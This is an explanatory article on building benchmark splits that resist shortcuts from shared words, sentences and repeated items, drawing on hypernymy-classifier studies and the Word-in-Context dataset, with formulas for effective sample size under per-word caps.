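# Designing train, development and test splits that resist shortcuts from shared words and repeated items

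## What a split is for, and how shared material defeats it

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers on which researchers compare machine-learning models. Each question with its answer is an item, and the answer is the item's label. The benchmark's builders divide the items into a training set, a development set and a test set, and this division is called the split. Researchers quote a model's score on the test set. How much they can conclude from that score depends on what the test items share with the items the model learned from.

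### The three sets

The training program compares the model's answers on the training set with the labels and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, so that the answers match the labels more often. Developers make other choices, such as how big the model should be or when to stop training, by comparing several variants on the development set, which many authors call the validation set. They don't use the test set until the model is finished. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test as a common rule of thumb, and allows only a single use of the test set.

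Developers should use the test set only once because repeated testing can fit a model to it, even if nobody trains the model on the test items. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain how this happens in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. A developer who runs the test after every change will notice which changes raise the score and keep those, so the model comes to fit the peculiarities of that test set. The development set is for these repeated trials.

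The test score estimates how the model would do on items that nobody has collected yet. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) distinguishes perceived performance, measured on the test set, from true performance over the whole population of interest. If the test data depend on the data used to build the model, perceived performance rises above true performance, because the model can exploit patterns that hold in both sets but not in the whole population.

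Suppose a test has two possible answers, equally common, and the text of 40 of its 100 items also occurs in the training set. These 40 are seen items, and the other 60 are novel. A model that has only memorised the training set gets all 40 seen items right and guesses on the novel ones, getting about 30 right. It scores about 70%, although its accuracy on novel items is about 50%. If a share *s* of the test items is seen, a model that answers all of those from memory and has accuracy *a* on novel items scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. The formula assumes perfect recall, so real inflation from copied items may well be smaller.

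Copies are the easy case, because everyone agrees that a copy is not new. But every test item resembles the training items in some respects, and some resemblance is desirable. Jurafsky and Martin advise that the test set should reflect the language the model will be used on, so a system for transcribing chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures. They add that statistical models predict poorly when training and test texts differ as much as Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal*. The designer therefore needs test items that resemble the training items in most ways, but whose answers the model still has to work out. Whether a given resemblance is harmless depends on what the designer wants the score to measure.

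### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict a dataset's labels without the skill that the designers want to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a school example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Alice has spent weeks reading about Hannibal, while Bob memorized the book chapter the night before the exam. A multiple-choice question asks how many elephants Hannibal had in his army. Bob gets the better grade, so he looks like the better history student until someone asks him a question that the chapter doesn't answer.

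The usual way to divide a dataset is a random split, which assigns each item to a set by chance. A random split does not expose a model that relies on a shortcut found throughout the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons, which are also smaller, at the top left or bottom right. A model could therefore tell the two apart by shape, size or position, and all three rules work as well on a randomly chosen test set as they did in training. Such a test set does catch a model that has learned accidents of individual training pictures, since those accidents do not recur. To catch a model that relies on position, the designer has to include test pictures with stars in new places.

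The presence of a cue in the data does not prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) makes this point about MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word "never" is present (an odds ratio of 2.86), but that alone does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. Similarly, shared words and sentences give a model the opportunity to answer from memory, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model does.

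### Two meanings of "lexical overlap"

The literature uses "lexical overlap" in two senses. In one, it means words that occur in both the training and test sets, as in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015). *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), which concerns data for rewriting sentences at a different level of formality, uses the phrase in the same sense but also counts shared sequences of up to five words.

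McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, use the phrase for words shared by the two sentences within one item. In one of their pairs, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could label this pair correctly by treating a sentence as implying any other sentence made of its words. If the judge and the actor trade places in the first sentence only, the words stay the same, but the first sentence no longer implies the second. Ravuru and Srivastava also use the phrase for this cue, so readers of current papers have to check which sense each paper uses.

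The confusion matters because a split can change only the sharing between sets. The words "judge" and "actor" appear in both sentences of their item whichever set the item is in. "Word overlap" is the safer name for sharing between sets, provided that whoever reports it also says whether the figure is the proportion of test words that occur in training or the proportion of test items whose words do.

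### The Word-in-Context task

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, introduced the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC), a benchmark that makes these questions easy to see because its items are short and each depends on a single word. Each item has a target word, which is a noun or a verb, and two contexts, which are sentences or phrases containing that word. The model must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, write this rule as an equation. For a target word *w* and contexts *c*₁ and *c*₂, the label is "same meaning" if sense(*w*, *c*₁) = sense(*w*, *c*₂), and "different meaning" otherwise.

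In one published example, the target word is "bed". The contexts are "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep", and the label is "different meaning". In another, the target word is "window". One context is "The expanded window will give us time to catch the thieves", and the other mentions a "two-hour window of clear weather" for working on the lawn. Both windows are stretches of time, so the label is "same meaning", although the words "thieves" and "lawn" don't indicate that.

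The contexts are usage examples from dictionaries and similar resources. Two contexts are labeled as having the same meaning if the resource lists them under the same sense. The two labels are equally frequent in each set, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

One of the simpler systems that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados set up illustrates the different roles of the development and test sets. It turns each of the two contexts into a vector, a list of numbers, and answers "same meaning" if the distance between the vectors is below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off by trying values in steps of 0.02 on the development set, then used the test set to measure how well it worked on other data.

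The format has a built-in safeguard. The same target word appears in both contexts, so a model that represents "bed" identically wherever it occurs gains nothing from comparing the two uses, and Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados expect such a model to do no better than chance. That holds as long as the model has not learned the labels of earlier items about "bed".

### The same word, the same sentence, the same item

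Suppose the river item is in the test set, and the training set has other items about "bed", with other sentences. The sets then share a target word. A model could learn that the answer for "bed" was usually "different meaning" and repeat it, which Levy and colleagues would call lexical memorisation. This helps only if most of the training labels for the word match the test label, so it gains nothing when the training labels are evenly mixed. If three training items about "bed" all had the label "different meaning", the model would get the river item right without using either sentence.

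The training sentences may also teach the model that rivers have beds. Most people would count this real knowledge about the word as part of the skill. A higher score on shared target words could come from this knowledge or from a shortcut. Whether the overlap matters also depends on what the model is for. A dictionary publisher who wants to sort new sentences for a fixed list of words, and already has labelled sentences for each one, loses nothing if the test words occur in training, because the model will be used on those same words. The overlap is a problem for somebody who wants to know whether a model understands words in context more generally.

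Now suppose that the sets share a sentence. The sentence about the glass of water is paired with the river sentence in the test set and with a different sentence in the training set. A model could memorize the label the sentence had in training, though this will often help little. But if a sentence is the source's only example of its sense, no other sentence can match it, so every item that contains it has the label "different meaning", and a model that has memorized that label can label the test item correctly without using the other sentence.

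Shared sentences also make it possible to deduce some test labels from training labels, which follows from the equation above. A third sentence could be "The hotel room had only one bed" (an invented example). If the training set pairs it with the glass-of-water sentence under the label "same meaning", and with the river sentence under the label "different meaning", then the glass-of-water sentence uses "bed" in the hotel sense and the river sentence does not. The two test sentences must therefore differ in meaning, so the test label is known even though the test pair is new. Two training labels of "same meaning" would also determine the test label, but two labels of "different meaning" would not, since a word can have three or more senses.

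The last case is a repeated item. If the "window" item is in both the training set and the test set, a model can remember the answer without needing a lean in the labels or any deduction. Swapping the two sentences does not change the label, so a reversed copy helps a model as much as an exact one, but a naive search for duplicates would miss it. If the label is wrong in both sets, memorization even scores better than careful reading, because the test counts the wrong label as correct.

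A ban on shared target words keeps repeated items out of different splits, because a repeated item always repeats its target word, but it can still let through repeated sentences. WiC's website lists another example with the target word "air" and the context "Open a window and let in some air". The format allows the same sentence to appear in an item about "window", and the two items would then share a sentence but no target word. A model would probably gain little from this, since the label it remembered was for a different word, but a designer who wants no repeated text has to check for repeated sentences separately.

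Some kinds of sharing can be far more common than others within one dataset. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, counted them in a benchmark whose items consist of two sentences and a condition, such as "The number of people", with a rating from 1 to 5 for how similar the sentences are in that respect. The condition is roughly equivalent to WiC's target word. In the test set, 40.75% of the conditions and 27.08% of the sentences also appeared in training. So did 1.96% of the combinations of one sentence with its condition, 0.38% of the sentence pairs, and only two of the 4,732 complete items. A check for duplicate items alone would have found those two and missed the other sharing. Zhang and colleagues warn that this other sharing may inflate scores, but they did not measure by how much.

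All of this concerns the benchmark's own training set, which the designer controls. Current language models have already been trained on much of the internet before they are given that set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that evaluators therefore neither know nor control what a model has already seen. Earlier exposure to benchmark material is called contamination, and no split can undo it. WiC is an obvious candidate because its website offers the test labels for download, and Zhou and colleagues built new items in the WiC format for this reason.

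Every ban on sharing within the benchmark removes items or restricts which split they can go in, so the designer has to decide which kinds of sharing to forbid, which to limit, and which only to report as a figure in the documentation. WiC, for example, excludes repeated sentences from its test and development sets but only caps the number of items per target word.

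## How a repeated word gives away the label

Much of the evidence that trained models exploit repeated words comes from a simpler task than WiC. Each item is a pair of words without sentences, and the model must decide whether the first word, *x*, implies the second, *y*. The typical true pair is (cat, animal), where *y* is a category that contains *x*. Linguists call this relation hypernymy, and "animal" a hypernym of "cat". Some datasets also count other implications as true, such as (flu, fever), where the first thing causes the second.

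Levy and colleagues used this task to define lexical memorisation, in which a classifier learns that a particular word in a particular position is a strong sign of the label. If many true training pairs end in "animal", the classifier may accept any pair that ends in "animal". It will then get (cat, animal) right but also accept (sofa, animal).

Weeds, Clarke and colleagues had noticed the effect a year earlier, in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms* (2014). They worried that their classifiers were picking up facts about words from the training labels, so they replaced each word's data with random numbers. These numbers identified each word but carried no information about its meaning, so a classifier that did well with them must have been remembering words. Weeds and colleagues concluded that knowing a word's place in the hierarchy of categories should not help on a fair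 test. Levy and colleagues then asked how much of the classifiers' success came from this kind of knowledge, and what was left without it.

### The pairs and the score

Levy and colleagues used Wikipedia to compute a vector for each word that records which other words tend to occur near it. They computed these vectors in nine ways, then trained classifiers on labelled word pairs. Each classifier received the pair's two vectors joined end to end, their difference, or the vector of one word alone.

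They ran the experiments on five datasets, whose false pairs were made in different ways. In BLESS, a false pair combines a noun with one of its parts, another member of its category or a random noun. The builders of the Baroni dataset took true pairs from the lexical database WordNet, shuffled the second words to make false pairs and checked the results by hand, according to *Inclusive yet Selective* (Roller, Erk and Boleda, 2014). A word like "animal" is therefore the second word in about as many false pairs as true ones.

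The scores are F1 scores, calculated as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of accepted pairs that are true and recall *R* is the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts. A classifier that accepts every pair has perfect recall, so it can get a respectable F1 without learning anything. If a proportion *p* of the pairs is true, its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is .667 when half the pairs are true.

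### A classifier that can only remember

For the first experiment, Levy and colleagues split each dataset at random into 70% training, 5% validation and 25% test. One classifier received only the identity of the second word, *y*, as a list with a 1 in that word's place and a 0 for every other word. It could only learn how often each second word was part of a true pair. Another classifier received both this list and the word vectors. The table compares the classifiers' F1 scores with the score for accepting every pair, which follows from the proportion of true pairs in each dataset.

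| Dataset | True pairs | Accept every pair | Identity of *y* only | Word vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 880 of 2,940 | .461 | .346 | .437 |
| BLESS 2011 | 1,337 of 14,547 | .168 | .960 | .960 |
| Baroni 2012 | 1,385 of 2,770 | .667 | .638 | .802 |
| Turney 2014 | 920 of 1,692 | .704 | .644 | .747 |
| Levy 2014 | 945 of 12,602 | .140 | .302 | .370 |

The most striking result is on BLESS, where a classifier with no information about meaning or about *x* scored .960, and adding word vectors did not improve the score. A count in *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) helps to explain why. In the 90% of BLESS that the paper used for its main tests, the 1,185 true pairs had only 129 different second words, many of them general ones like "animal" and "object". Each second word appeared in about nine true pairs on average, so a random split nearly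 always puts some of those pairs in the training set. Memorizing second words also accounts for most of the score on the Levy 2014 dataset, which comes from medical texts.

The other three datasets are weaker evidence, because the identity-only classifier got a lower F1 on them than it would have by accepting every pair. It may still have learned something, since a classifier can lose F1 by being too cautious, but scores this low can't show that memory accounted for much of the performance. Levy and colleagues base their argument on the larger datasets, where the vectors added less than 10 points.

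On the Baroni dataset, remembering words' labels may even have lowered accuracy. The 1,385 true pairs have 1,016 different second words, so most second words occur in one true pair and, after the shuffling, in about one false pair. If the true pair is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a classifier that remembers the word's label gets the test pair wrong. The same would happen in WiC if a target word had two items with opposite labels, one on each side of the split.

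Weeds and colleagues compared classifiers in a similar way. *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (Santus, Lenci and colleagues, 2016) reports the classifiers' scores on slightly reduced versions of the datasets. On pairs from BLESS, a classifier given only the second word's vector reached an F1 of .978, compared with .967 for one given both words. Weeds and colleagues also built a dataset from WordNet in which no word occurs more than once in the same position. On that dataset, the classifier given only the second word scored .663, roughly what accepting every pair would score in a balanced set, and the one given both words scored .741.

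### Taking the shared words away

In their second experiment, Levy and colleagues made memorisation impossible by dividing the vocabulary into training words and test words and keeping only pairs whose two words came from the same set. This removed about half of each dataset. Later work, including *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), took the same precaution.

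The next table gives F1 on these lexical splits for the best classifier that used only the vector of *y* and for the best trained classifier of any kind. The last column gives F1 for a method that learns only a cut-off. It accepts a pair if the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a standard measure of how similar two words' contexts are, is high enough.

| Dataset | Vector of *y* only | Best trained classifier | Cosine similarity |
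|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | .375 | .408 | .461 |
| BLESS 2011 | .637 | .665 | .197 |
| Baroni 2012 | .663 | .774 | .788 |
| Turney 2014 | .649 | .696 | .642 |
| Levy 2014 | .324 | .324 | .231 |

The best score on BLESS fell from .960 to .665. The loss of memorisation may not explain the whole fall, because the classifiers also had far fewer pairs to learn from. Shwartz and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger training sets and saw no dramatic drop.

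The first word mattered little, which is more surprising. In four of the five datasets, a classifier without any information about *x* came within five points of the best one. Nobody can judge whether (*x*, animal) is true without knowing *x*, so a classifier that does almost as well without it probably relies on some other cue. BLESS and Levy 2014 again provide most of the evidence, since on the other three datasets the *y*-only score is no better than the score from accepting every pair. This comparison is approximate, because dropping half the pairs may have changed the proportion of true ones. The exception to the five-point margin is the Baroni dataset, where the second words are shuffled so that a category word gives no clue to the label, and the classifiers needed *x* to do better than .663.

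Cosine similarity beat every trained classifier on two datasets, Kotlerman and Baroni. The Kotlerman result may mean little, because accepting every pair would also score .461. *HyperLex* (2016) describes a similar reversal on a dataset where people rated how strongly one word implies another. Models trained on a random split gave high scores to pairs ending in "animal" and beat the untrained methods, but on a lexical split many of the trained models did not beat the best untrained ones.

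Levy and colleagues suspected that their classifiers had learned to recognise category words in general. Even if "animal" is missing from the training set, its vector resembles those of category words that are in it. In an example from Shwartz and colleagues, "device" is in the training part of BLESS and "appliance" is in the test part. The two words have similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned to accept pairs ending in "device" will tend to accept pairs ending in "appliance" too.

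### Pairs that ought to fail

The third experiment tested this suspicion. Levy and colleagues took the true pairs in the test set and combined each first word with every second word, leaving out the original pairs. Three true pairs such as (cat, animal), (banana, fruit) and (car, vehicle) yield six mismatched pairs, including (banana, animal). A few mismatched pairs may be true, because a word like "object" fits almost anything, but most are false.

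They defined a classifier's match error as the share of mismatched pairs it accepts. A classifier that can tell whether two words belong together should have high recall and a match error near zero. If a classifier ignores *x*, its recall and match error should be about the same. Suppose it accepts every pair ending in "animal" or "fruit" and rejects every pair ending in "vehicle". It accepts two of the three true pairs and four of the six mismatched ones, so its recall and match error are both two thirds.

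Across all datasets and classifier types, match error was about 0.935 times recall. At that rate, a classifier that accepts 80% of the true pairs also accepts about 75% of the mismatched ones, so it hardly uses the first word to check the second.

None of the words in these pairs had occurred in training, so the classifiers were not remembering "animal". The lexical split had stopped them from memorising individual words, but they could still learn that a pair is probably true if *y* is a category word, because that rule works equally well on new words. The scores on the lexical split suggested this once Levy and colleagues ran a classifier without *x*, but only the mismatched pairs showed directly that the classifiers accepted false pairs made from plausible parts.

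Two other groups found the same weakness. Shwartz and colleagues added 139 mismatched pairs, including (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), to a BLESS test set, and the best trained classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over the 100 highest-ranked pairs, which is 1 if they are all true, dropped from .995 to .575. The same score for an untrained measure that compares the contexts of the two words rose slightly, from .818 to .882. Santus and colleagues tested a classifier that uses nine statistics, such as the frequency of each word, on 3,200 mismatched pairs. It accepted up to 100% of them when they were made from words in its true training pairs. Both experiments allowed training words in the test, so neither separates memory for "animal" from a general preference for category words. Levy and colleagues' version does, so it is the more informative test of which shortcuts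 remain after a lexical split.

### Why the classifiers could not compare the words

The simplest classifiers cannot compare *x* with *y* because their arithmetic does not include the dot product of the two vectors. This product, written *x*·*y*, is the sum of the results of multiplying the vectors position by position. Levy and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

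One of their classifiers was a support vector machine, which scores a new pair by comparing it with certain training pairs. The formula for the comparison is called the kernel. If the vectors are joined end to end and the kernel is linear, the comparison of (*x*, *y*) with a training pair (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ) is

*K* = *x*·*x*ₛ + *y*·*y*ₛ

The first term measures how much the new first word resembles the old first word, and the second term does the same for the second words. If the classifier receives the difference between the vectors instead, the formula becomes

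*K* = *x*·*x*ₛ + *y*·*y*ₛ − *x*·*y*ₛ − *y*·*x*ₛ

The extra terms lower the result if a word resembles the training word in the opposite position. Neither formula contains *x*·*y*, so neither measures whether the new pair's two words are related. Such a classifier scores the pair (banana, animal) highly if "banana" resembles the first words of true pairs and "animal" resembles the second words.

Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, derive the same result more simply. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the products. With joined vectors, half of the weights apply to *x* and the other half to *y*. The score is therefore a sum of separate parts,

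score(*x*, *y*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*y*) + *c*

where *a* depends only on the first word, *b* depends only on the second, and *c* is a constant. The classifier accepts a pair if its score is above zero. The same form holds for the difference of the vectors.

Four pairs are enough to defeat a score of this form. Adding up the parts gives

score(cat, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(cat, fruit) + score(banana, animal)

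because each side contains the same two first words, the same two second words and the constant twice. If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is above zero. The right side must then be above zero too, so at least one of the false pairs has a positive score and the classifier accepts it. More training data would not help, and neither would any way of splitting the data.

Levy and colleagues say that polynomial kernels have the same flaw, but the argument is weaker there. Squaring the first kernel produces the term 2(*x*·*x*ₛ)(*y*·*y*ₛ), which depends on both words at once. A weighted sum of many such terms can come close to *x*·*y*, so a classifier with a squared kernel could in principle learn to compare the words. The tests included classifiers of this kind, and they followed the same pattern, possibly because they had too little data. Many of the vectors had 500 numbers,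 which gives 250,000 products of a number from *x* with a number from *y*, while the largest dataset had fewer than 15,000 pairs even before Levy and colleagues dropped half of it.

### What makes a word look like a category

The part *b*(*y*) scores how much a word looks like a category, and both groups examined what contributes to that score. Levy and colleagues found high weights for neighbouring words such as "other", "such" and "including". These come from phrases like "animals such as cats", which linguists call Hearst patterns after Marti Hearst, who used them in 1992 to collect hypernyms from text. Other cues were specific to one dataset, such as the neighbour "psychosomatic", which had a high weight in the medical dataset, where many words imply "symptom".

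Roller and Erk looked for the words whose vectors lay closest to the learned weights for *y*. If the classifier had stored a list of training words, those words should have been the closest, but few of the closest words were in the datasets. The closest contexts were overwhelmingly Hearst patterns. So the classifiers had learned a real fact about English, that category words often come before "such as". Roller and Erk regard this as useful information, and it is, as long as something else checks whether the category fits the first word.

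The vectors may make that check difficult. Levy and colleagues point out that the phrase "animals such as cats" leaves a trace in the vector for "animal", which comes before "such", and another in the vector for "cat", which comes after it. Neither trace records that the two words occurred in the same phrase. Levy and colleagues therefore doubted that vectors for single words contain enough information to determine how one word relates to another.

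### Putting the comparison back

They tried two kernels that do include *x*·*y*. One was a standard non-linear kernel, the Gaussian or RBF kernel, applied to the difference of the vectors. It squares the distance between two pairs, and the square contains *x*·*y* among its terms. They designed the other themselves:

*K* = (*x*·*y* × *x*ₛ·*y*ₛ)^(α/2) × (*x*·*x*ₛ × *y*·*y*ₛ)^((1 − α)/2)

The first bracket is large if the words within each pair are similar, and the second is large if the two pairs resemble each other word by word. The number α sets their relative weight.

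With these kernels, match error fell to 0.618 times recall. A classifier accepting 80% of true pairs would now accept about 49% of mismatched ones, which is better but still poor. F1 improved less. The better of the two new kernels scored higher than the better linear one on the Baroni dataset (.859 against .769) and on BLESS (.687 against .665), but slightly lower on Turney (.691 against .696). Levy and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the kernels being non-linear, regardless of which terms they contain.

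It makes sense that the Baroni dataset gained most, because its false pairs are shuffled, so their words are mostly unrelated and a similarity measure can identify them. BLESS also has false pairs like (cat, dog), whose words are closely related although neither is a type of the other. Similarity doesn't help with those pairs and may mislead.

Roller and Erk's later tests fit this explanation. Using splits without shared words, they found that the kernel designed by Levy and colleagues scored .893 on the Baroni dataset, against .794 for a linear classifier on joined vectors. On BLESS, the kernel scored only .488, against .612 for the linear classifier. They then built a model that combines similarity with several category detectors and a measure of whether one word's contexts include the other's. It scored .901 on the Baroni dataset and .631 on BLESS. When they removed the category detectors,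 the score fell by .136 on BLESS but rose slightly on the Baroni dataset. So whether the category cue looks like a shortcut or a strength depends heavily on how the dataset's builders chose the false pairs.

### Current language models

All of these classifiers learned the relation from a few thousand labelled pairs. A current language model has already been trained on a great many sentences about cats and animals before it sees the task, so memorising the labels helps it less. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Without any training on the dataset, it ranked a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one 97% of the time.

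Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model so that its yes-or-no answers about a pair would agree with how readily it produces the category word itself, for example after "A poodle is a kind of". The correlation between the two was .942 on a random split, .923 when the sets shared no category words and .933 when they shared no words at all, so removing the overlap made little difference to this method. However, these figures measure the model's consistency, not whether its answers are correct. The study also did not include a test like the one that exposed the older classifiers, which used mismatched pairs after a lexical split.

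Another recent test reverses the word pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal vectors, that label the relation between two words. Reversing the words, and changing the correct label to match, lowered accuracy on hypernymy by only .07 to .09. This suggests that the probes had learned much about the direction of the relation. But a probe that could only tell category words from other words would also pass, because the position of "animal" would be enough to give the right label. That probe would fail on (banana, animal), so reversed pairs can't replace mismatched ones.

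### Mismatched pairs as training and test items

Designers can add mismatched pairs to the dataset so that a category word no longer predicts the label. Santus and colleagues added their 3,200 mismatched pairs to the existing 3,200 random pairs and labeled them all "random". After training on the enlarged set, their classifier misclassified 576 of the 6,400 as hypernyms. It therefore accepted at most 18% of the mismatched pairs, compared with up to 100% for the earlier classifier.

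The classifier's overall F1 fell from 90.7% to 84%. The new training pairs may have caused some of this drop, but the second test was also harder because it included mismatched pairs and the first did not.

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, compared two ways of training a classifier, using the same test for both. They covered many kinds of relations, including parts and past tenses, and the training and test sets shared no words. They then added more and more random pairs to the test set, up to five times its original size. The precision of an ordinary classifier fell rapidly, which confirms that a lexical split alone does not produce a classifier that can reject unrelated words. A classifier also trained on reversed and mismatched pairs lost little precision, but its recall was much lower because it rejected many true pairs as well.

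Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, combined both precautions in one benchmark on the relation between a named thing and its category. Each true pair, such as George Washington and "President of the United States", has false counterparts. Some use a category from anywhere, such as "river". Others use one from the same broad class, such as "astronomer", and these are harder because a model that accepts any category suited to a person will get them wrong. The training and test sets share no names or category words, so a model cannot rely on having learned that "president" was usually right.

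In WiC, the counterpart of a mismatched pair is a new pairing of sentences for the same target word. The three sentences about "bed" from the previous section make one "same meaning" item and two "different meaning" items. If all three items are in the test set, a model that answers from the word "bed" alone gives the same answer each time and gets at least one wrong. Each WiC set has equal numbers of the two labels, but the items for a single word can still have mostly or only one label.

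## Limiting the number of items per target word

A target-word cap is an upper limit on the number of items that share a target word. WiC has a cap of three in its development and test sets and none in its training set. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced the cap because they wanted these sets to cover "as many unique words as possible". The cap makes test scores more precise, but it does much less to stop a model from relying on remembered words.

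### Building the three sets

WiC's sentences come from an initial collection of 23,949 examples from WordNet, 10,564 from the volunteer-written online dictionary Wiktionary and 636 from VerbNet, a database of verbs. For each word, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados formed every possible pair of examples in which both contained the word itself. They needed this condition because WordNet attaches its examples to groups of synonyms, so an example may contain a synonym instead of the target word.

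A word with *k* example sentences has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible sentence pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten sentences and 780 for forty. Without a limit, a few words with long dictionary entries could fill much of the dataset.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados chose the test and development items first, allowing no more than three items per target word and no sentence in more than one item. For the first release, they set aside 2,000 test items and 1,000 development items this way. They then balanced the two labels in each set and made sure that no sentence occurred in more than one set. The remaining pairs became training items if neither sentence was in the test or development set, which left 9,840 training items that could repeat words and sentences freely.

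The last step was to remove items that depended on subtle distinctions. WordNet lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", including "move fast" and "travel rapidly", which few people would call different meanings. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed a pair if its two senses were direct neighbours in WordNet's network, had the same parent, or shared one of 44 broad categories, such as "shape" or "event". To check this step, they asked two people to label samples of the items without a dictionary. The labellers' average accuracy was 80.5% on the kept items and 57% on the removed ones. The step cut the first release to 7,612 training, 702 development and 1,366 test items.

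The current release has different sizes. *XL-WiC* (Raganato, Pasini and colleagues, 2020), which extends the task to twelve more languages, lists them as follows. The last column shows the average number of items per word.

| Set | Items | Different target words | Items per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,428 | 1,265 | 4.3 |
| Development | 638 | 599 | 1.07 |
| Test | 1,400 | 1,184 | 1.18 |

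The revised WiC paper gives the number of different words in the test set as 1,256 in its text and 1,184 in its table. The table lists 1,256 as the number of training words, so the figure in the text is probably a copying error. Raganato and colleagues' figure of 1,265 looks like 1,256 with two digits swapped. The first version of the paper had a similar mismatch, with 1,174 test words in the text and 1,227 in the table.

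The WiC training set averages 4.3 items per word, so the cap of three cannot have applied to it. Later descriptions sometimes miss this. Garí Soler, Apidianaki and Allauzen (2019) write in *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* that each word in WiC has at most three items, without limiting this to the development and test sets.

The test set has 1,400 items for 1,184 words, so the average is far below the cap of three items per word. Each word can account for at most two of the 216 extra items, so between 968 and 1,076 words have exactly one item. The ban on repeated sentences and the removal of subtle distinctions probably contributed to this, and the cap itself may have affected few words.

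The training set also has a larger share of verbs. In the first release, verbs made up 52% of the training items, 41% of the test items and 38% of the development items. The cap may be part of the reason, since a verb like "run" can supply dozens of training items but no more than three test items.

### Why many items about one word count for less

If a model confuses the senses of "club", it will probably get several items about the word wrong, so a tenth item adds little to what the first nine showed. A test with 1,000 items about ten words therefore measures general skill with words less precisely than one with 1,000 items about 1,000 words.

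Statisticians express this with the within-word correlation *r*, the proportion of the variation in results that comes from differences between words. If *r* is 0, a model's result on one item about a word does not help predict its result on another. If *r* is 1, the model gets either all of a word's items right or all of them wrong.

Call the variance of one item's result *v*. The total for *m* independent items would have variance *mv*. If the items share a word, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different items adds *rv*, so the variance becomes

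*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and the statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing the number of items *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would measure the score equally precisely:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The formula is for groups of equal size. If the sizes differ, the average is a reasonable substitute, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

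WiC's test set has 1,400 items, an average of 1.18 per word. If we assume *r* is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 1,375, so repeating words reduces it very little. Even if *r* were 1, the effective size would be 1,184, the number of different words.

By contrast, one of the new datasets that Zhou and colleagues built in the WiC format has 2,798 items but only 20 target words, or about 140 items per word. With the same *r*, its effective size is about 188. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for WiC and nearly 6 for this dataset, although it has twice as many items. Adding more items about the same 20 words would barely reduce this margin, because the effective size cannot exceed 20/*r*, which is 200 here.

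The words average 140 items each, but "java" has 824 and "digit" has 10. If every item counted equally, "java" would account for 29% of the score and the effective size would be about 63. Zhou and colleagues instead computed the accuracy for each word and averaged the 20 results. This raises the effective size to about 163, assuming for simplicity that *r* and the variance are the same for all words. Averaging by word therefore gives some of the benefit of a cap without removing any items, but it does not increase the number of words.

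The assumed value of *r* seems reasonable for this dataset. Zhou and colleagues report accuracies for each word. When the larger Llama 3 model answers without explanations, its accuracies imply an *r* of about .05 without a list of possible senses and about .11 with one. The value may well differ for other models and words.

Benchmarks outside the WiC family show how much *r* can vary. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of one model's score across draws was 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the set contained ten variants from each of ten templates. The estimate of *r* was .74, so a model that solved one variant usually solved the others. For programming tasks grouped by the software project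 they came from, *r* was about .04. Drawing 40 of these tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

The next table applies the formula to a test of 1,400 items, using the assumed *r* of .1 and the .74 that Qiu measured for maths templates.

| Items per word | Different words | Effective size, *r* = .1 | Effective size, *r* = .74 |
|---|---|---|---|
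| 1.18 | 1,184 | 1,375 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 467 | 1,167 | 565 |
| 10 | 140 | 737 | 183 |
| 140 | 10 | 94 | 13 |

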